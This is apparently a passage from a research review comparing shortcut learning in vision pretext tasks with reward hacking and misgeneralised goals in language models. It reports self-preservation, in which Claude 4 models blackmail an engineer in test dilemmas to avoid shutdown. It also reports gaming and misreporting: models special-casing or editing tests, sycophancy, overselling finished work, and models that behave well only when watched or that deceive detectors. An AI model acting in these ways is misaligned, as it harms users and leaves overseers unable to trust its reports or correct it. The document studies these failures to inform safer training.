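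An invented example shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.05, and a model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use a local trick than to reason about the grader. After 200 rounds in one environment, both have grown by a factor of about 17,000, so the trick is still 1,000 times more common. If the 200 rounds are instead split evenly among 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced for only 10 rounds and grows by a factor of 1.6. Reasoning about the grader is still reinforced for all 200 rounds and ends up about ten times more common than any one trick.

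*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The toy model assumes that a strategy learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true of real AI models.

But doing the task properly also works in every environment, so training on varied environments favours it over tricks that work only in some. Whether the model ends up doing the task properly or seeking reward depends on how often each is rewarded and how common each was beforehand. If the graders were perfect, both would earn the same reward and training would favour neither.

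### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a different failure. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that this was largely due to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations in which the model could not use tools.

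They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better. They got these by adding instructions when generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. They then tried a very different kind of data, conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

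| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The methods in the last two rows look equally good on the original test, but they differed on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of behaviour. In those audits, training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training on cases like those in a test therefore makes the test less useful for detecting the wider problem.

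Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone. Most of the advice data's effect came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations made the difference.

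Other results also suggest this. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Performance on the dilemmas also improved faster when the researchers made safety training more varied by adding unnecessary tools and more complicated instructions to simple chat tasks. This is consistent with the hypothesis about reward-seeking, because the graders in these tasks were meant to reward the behaviour the developers wanted.

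None of this shows that the methods prevent reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it, and that developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. METR similarly recommends using detected hacks to repair the scoring program. Penalising the model when a monitor detects a hack is easier, but the model still earns reward for the hacks that the monitor misses.

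## How far the comparison with alignment training holds

Fixing a scoring program after a model has exploited it is much like leaving gaps between jigsaw tiles so that a network cannot match their edges. In both cases, the system satisfied a proxy objective in a way its designers did not intend, and the designers then changed the task. The table compares the main cases.

| Proxy | Intended solution | Cue used | How people noticed | Remedy | What remained |
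|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position of patches | Recognise parts of objects | Colour fringes | Odd matches between patches | Drop or blur colours | Part of the fringe signal |
| Order of jigsaw tiles | Recognise parts and arrange them | Edges and brightness | Expected them, then removed the fixes one by one | Gaps, normalised tiles | Colour matches across borders |
| Angle of a photograph | Recognise objects and their usual pose | Watermarks and text | Changes made by a lens network | The lens network | Faint cues spread over the whole image |
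| Whether a photograph is mirrored | Recognise writing, clothing and habits | Camera and JPEG traces | Heatmaps that peaked in empty corners | Random crops | The two traces combined |
| Direction of a video | Recognise natural motion | Black borders, camera movement | Very high accuracy, clusters of similar clips | Blacken borders, stabilise | Unknown effect on transfer |
| Matching two crops | Recognise what they show | Overall colour | Near-perfect matching, poor features | Distort each crop's colours | A loss that permits feature suppression |
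| Labels or captions | Recognise what photographs show | Camera and compression traces | Classifiers trained to detect the traces | Stronger augmentation | Weaker traces |
| Reward model's score | Give accurate, useful answers | Length | Comparison of answers of similar length | Penalties, balanced data, corrected scores | Other biases, such as overconfidence |
| Users' ratings of GPT-4o | Give accurate, useful answers | Flattery | Behaviour after release | Restore the previous version | A cause that nobody confirmed by retraining |
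| Passing automatic tests | Do the task | Flaws in the tests | Runs with implausible scores | Repair the tests | Unchecked inputs, undetected hacks |

Alignment researchers do not appear to have developed this comparison. The closest precedent is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a general machine learning review that treats many failures of neural networks as one problem. It cites Minderer and colleagues on pretext tasks and mentions reward hacking shortly afterwards, but does not compare the two. Some work on reward hacking cites the review, including *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses shortcuts in vision, but its examples are classifiers trained to predict human labels. The results in the table are published,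 but the lessons drawn from combining them are not an established view.

### Misspecified objectives and misgeneralised goals

A misspecified objective rewards something the designers do not want, so an unwanted solution scores at least as well in training as the intended one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the result as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. When a goal is misgeneralised, the objective scores every training example correctly, but the system learns a different goal that also fits those examples, and the difference appears only in new situations.

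The standard example of a misgeneralised goal comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that such an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was evidently hitting coins by accident.

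Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective that designers want, the one they write down, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between the first two, and misgeneralisation is a gap between the last two.

Most of the cases in the table can be sorted by whether the designers would already be dissatisfied with what the system does on its training examples. In CoinRun they would not, because the agent collects the coin. But an encoder that relies on colour fringes is already unsatisfactory on the training photographs, because its representation of them contains too little about objects. Similarly, an answer is already padded when the reward model scores it, and code that special-cases its tests is already wrong. Most pretext shortcuts therefore result from misspecified objectives, as do most cases of reward hacking.

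The same cue can cause either problem. When a watermark reveals a photograph's rotation, the objective is misspecified, because nobody wanted an encoder for predicting angles. A classifier that uses a watermark to recognise horses was trained on the label its designers wanted, and it fails only on horses without the watermark. Shah and colleagues count several such classifiers as having misgeneralised goals, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler and another that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The camera traces in encoders trained on labels and captions are mostly cases of misgeneralisation too.

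The contrastive loss is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues say that goals misgeneralise because the feedback is underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it equally well. That sounds like what Robinson and colleagues proved, that encoders can do equally well on the loss whether they keep a feature or discard it. But an encoder that discards shape is unsatisfactory even on its training photographs, so the objective is at fault as well.

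A reward model can turn misgeneralisation into misspecification. Suppose raters prefer longer answers only for the information in them, but the reward model learns to count words. It has misgeneralised, because it scores padded answers wrongly. A language model trained on those scores then has a misspecified objective, because padding raises its reward. If the raters also like flattery for its own sake, the reward model's training objective is misspecified too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together.

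Sometimes it is unclear whether the training feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour or the model generalised wrongly from good feedback. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suspected that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions, where informative answers were always best, and then pursued the same goal on harmful ones. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such questions, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

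Misgeneralised goals and misspecified objectives need different remedies. More varied training can correct a misgeneralised goal, because the objective already scores the new examples correctly. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. If the objective is misspecified, more examples scored the same way still reward the shortcut.

Vision researchers mostly kept the loss and changed the images so that a cue no longer predicted the answer. This achieves less than moving the coin in CoinRun, where the agent must then find the coin to earn the reward reliably. A network trained on images without colour fringes can still place patches by matching lines, without recognising any objects.

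General improvements in ability may not help with either problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a world model and a biased reward model. Improving the world model could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Why networks learn easy features

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn by which data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on those new examples but fails when conditions change, while the intended solution works in both cases.

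In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did well on new pictures arranged this way, but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned their location rather than their shape. Counting white pixels would also have distinguished the stars from the moons, because the moons were smaller.

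This definition fits the network that judged video speed well on one collection and barely better than chance on another. It fits colour fringes less well, because fringes would still reveal position in new photographs taken with similar lenses. The failure appears only when someone uses the encoder for another purpose.

Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons for shortcuts. First, the data contain cues that correlate with the right answer, and larger datasets still contain them. Second, training a network to tell classes apart rewards any feature that is sufficient for this, whether or not it captures what defines the class. Which feature the network learns depends on its architecture, the data, the loss and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used location to separate the stars from the moons.

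The conclusion that networks always learn the easiest solution is circular if "easy" just means whatever the network learned. It needs a measure of ease that does not depend on the outcome of training. Robinson and colleagues provide one by testing how accurately a linear classifier can read a feature from an untrained encoder. Colour could be read accurately, and training favoured it when images were easy to tell apart.

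Langosco and colleagues found that agents can prefer a simple cue even when it is unreliable. They trained some agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and others with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, although the cheese was always visible.

Recent work suggests that the preference for shortcuts can fade during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate handwritten digits below five from the rest, with the digits' colour as a shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, but the digits themselves became more important later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Their theory predicts that training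 on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the feature that is always correct.

The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, and that one feature gives the right answer every time. A pretext task may have no such feature. For instance, knowing about objects does not reveal the rotation of a photograph of a ball, but a watermark might. The networks in the table also still learned shortcuts, even though researchers trained them on batches far smaller than their datasets. The theoretical result is a good reason to doubt that networks *always* settle on the easiest solution, but not to expect longer training to remove shortcuts from pretext tasks.

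### Four lessons from vision

The vision cases suggest four lessons for people who design proxy objectives:

- A rising proxy score is no evidence of success.
- People find cues by looking, not by foresight.
- Each fix removes one cue.
- Correction depends on an independent test of the real aim.

The warning about proxy scores holds when comparing set-ups that offer different cues. Removing any of the tested fixes for jigsaw shortcuts raised puzzle accuracy and lowered detection scores, and on WebGPT longer answers accounted for almost all of the gain in reward. But within a single training run, a rising score can accompany real learning. Object accuracy rose along with rotation accuracy, and several pretext tasks clearly produced better encoders than no pretraining. So a rising score is some evidence of success, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the intended solution or a shortcut.

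To tell whether a model has learned the intended solution or a shortcut, researchers need a test on which the two would score differently. They can remove whatever the intended solution requires, as Shah and colleagues did by making the coin invisible. Geirhos and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as asking a model questions about a film without showing it the film. If the score stays high, the model did not need the film to answer the questions. This advice applies equally well to reward models and automatic graders.

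Researchers have had mixed success at predicting shortcuts. Noroozi and Favaro correctly expected networks to match the edges and brightness of tiles. Doersch and colleagues did not expect colour fringes, and Gidaris and colleagues thought that rotation needed no special precautions. Researchers also worried about a cue from H.264 video compression that did not matter in their test. Researchers can use foresight to list possible shortcuts, but they need experiments to find out which ones matter.

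Anticipating a problem is also of little use if nobody tests for it. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not test the GPT-4o update for it. Other cues may be impossible to list in advance. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants instead of asking where the user wants to meet. Nobody would think to vary whether there was a pandemic, because that never changed during training.

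Fixes differ in how many cues they affect. Subtracting the difference between green and magenta is very specific, whereas random cropping disrupts several cues at once, and the lens network can hide cues that nobody has named. After a specific fix, a model can switch to another cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The length penalty that made a language model sound more confident may be a similar case.

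But a small change to training can also have a large effect. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level, probably because the coin became the simplest reliable guide once running to the end no longer worked. A fix should generalise well if the intended solution is the next easiest to learn, and badly if another shortcut is easier. That would explain why CoinRun was simple to fix and patch puzzles, which also offered edges, brightness and fringes as shortcuts, were not.

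The need for an independent test is the best-supported of the four lessons. Transfer tests did not reveal most of the cues, but they were necessary to find out whether a cue did harm and whether a fix was worthwhile. Without them, nobody would have known that dropping colours could do more harm than the fringes did.

These tests were imperfect proxies too. Some of Pascal's horse photographs carried watermarks, and the lens network raised SimCLR's scores on some tasks while lowering them on others. The tests were still useful because their labels came from people looking for objects, so their flaws were mostly unrelated to those of the pretext tasks. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o was not independent of the training signal in this way.

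### Systems that act and model their graders

An agent's actions can change the situations it faces, even without access to its grader, whereas an encoder cannot edit its labels or influence which images it receives next. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent became more skilled, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some. A coding agent that can edit files has more direct options, including changing the tests.

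A language model may also learn about the grader itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task, and that this strategy transfers to other tasks. The results on o3 give this some support, but the attempt to repeat them on Olmo 3 did not reproduce the effect.

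If models do learn this, independent tests become less trustworthy. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable models, one that does what its designers intended and one that pursues another goal but knows that its designers may shut it down for behaving badly. The two behave identically in training, even if the objective is perfect. A test of behaviour would distinguish them only if the second model did not recognise it as a test. Pretext tasks did not have this problem, because an encoder processes a photograph in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

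Vision researchers could also test transfer easily, since they could reuse one set of labelled photographs for every new encoder. Alignment researchers often have no trusted measure of the real aim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. The post bases this on its writer's experience, not measured rates, but it suggests that misbehaviour is most common where tests are weakest.

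This difference is one of degree. For mathematics questions, researchers can hold an answer's correctness fixed and vary its length, which is as well controlled as many experiments on images. Makers of general-purpose encoders never had a complete test either, because they wanted their encoders to work on tasks nobody had thought of yet.

Shortcuts also have different consequences in the two settings. An encoder trained with planted arrows represented objects so poorly that it would be a bad starting point for almost any task, but it did not start doing anything new. Anthropic's models misbehaved more widely after learning to hack coding tests, and open models did so less consistently. A developer who overlooks a hack may therefore also miss its effects on behaviour unrelated to code.

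The encoder trained with arrows lacked the ability to do the intended task. Shah and colleagues define a system as having a misgeneralised goal only if it is still capable of the intended task, meaning that a little more training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. The encoder does not meet this definition, because a classifier could read almost nothing about objects from it. By contrast, o3 could recognise that the user did not want a precalculated answer, but it returned one anyway.

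This makes the language model's failure more worrying, but it also gives developers options they don't have with vision models. They can tell a model during training that a hack is allowed, which reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments, or train it on the reasons for good behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Shah and colleagues add that if a model contains the information that its actions are unwanted, researchers may be able to find that information and penalise the deception. They warn that training against such a detector could produce a model that deceives the detector too.

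### Cues that carry real information

Many of the cues called shortcuts are real regularities in the data, so a network that uses them has not necessarily made a mistake. The best-known argument for this view concerns adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) attributes these errors to patterns that people cannot see but that help predict an image's class. On this view, a network that uses the patterns has learned something true about the data but lacks the human preference for visible features.

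The same could be said of several cues in the table. Fringes show where a patch came from, and longer answers often contain more information. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the patterns behind adversarial examples are highly predictive, but still attribute the examples at least partly to shortcut learning, because a cue can be predictive on familiar data and fail elsewhere. They also acknowledge that human perception is not always the right standard. In medicine, for example, a system that notices what doctors miss may be what is needed.

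Minderer and colleagues' solution of keeping both representations works for an encoder because nobody has to choose which cues to use until they have a task and labels for it. A language model's developers cannot postpone the choice in the same way, since the model has to give one answer, which will either agree with the user or not.

The argument is strongest for cues like length and agreement, which are sometimes part of a good answer, and much weaker for flaws in automatic tests. The code that special-cased the Fibonacci tests exploited a real regularity in the tests, but that regularity gives no information about Fibonacci numbers.
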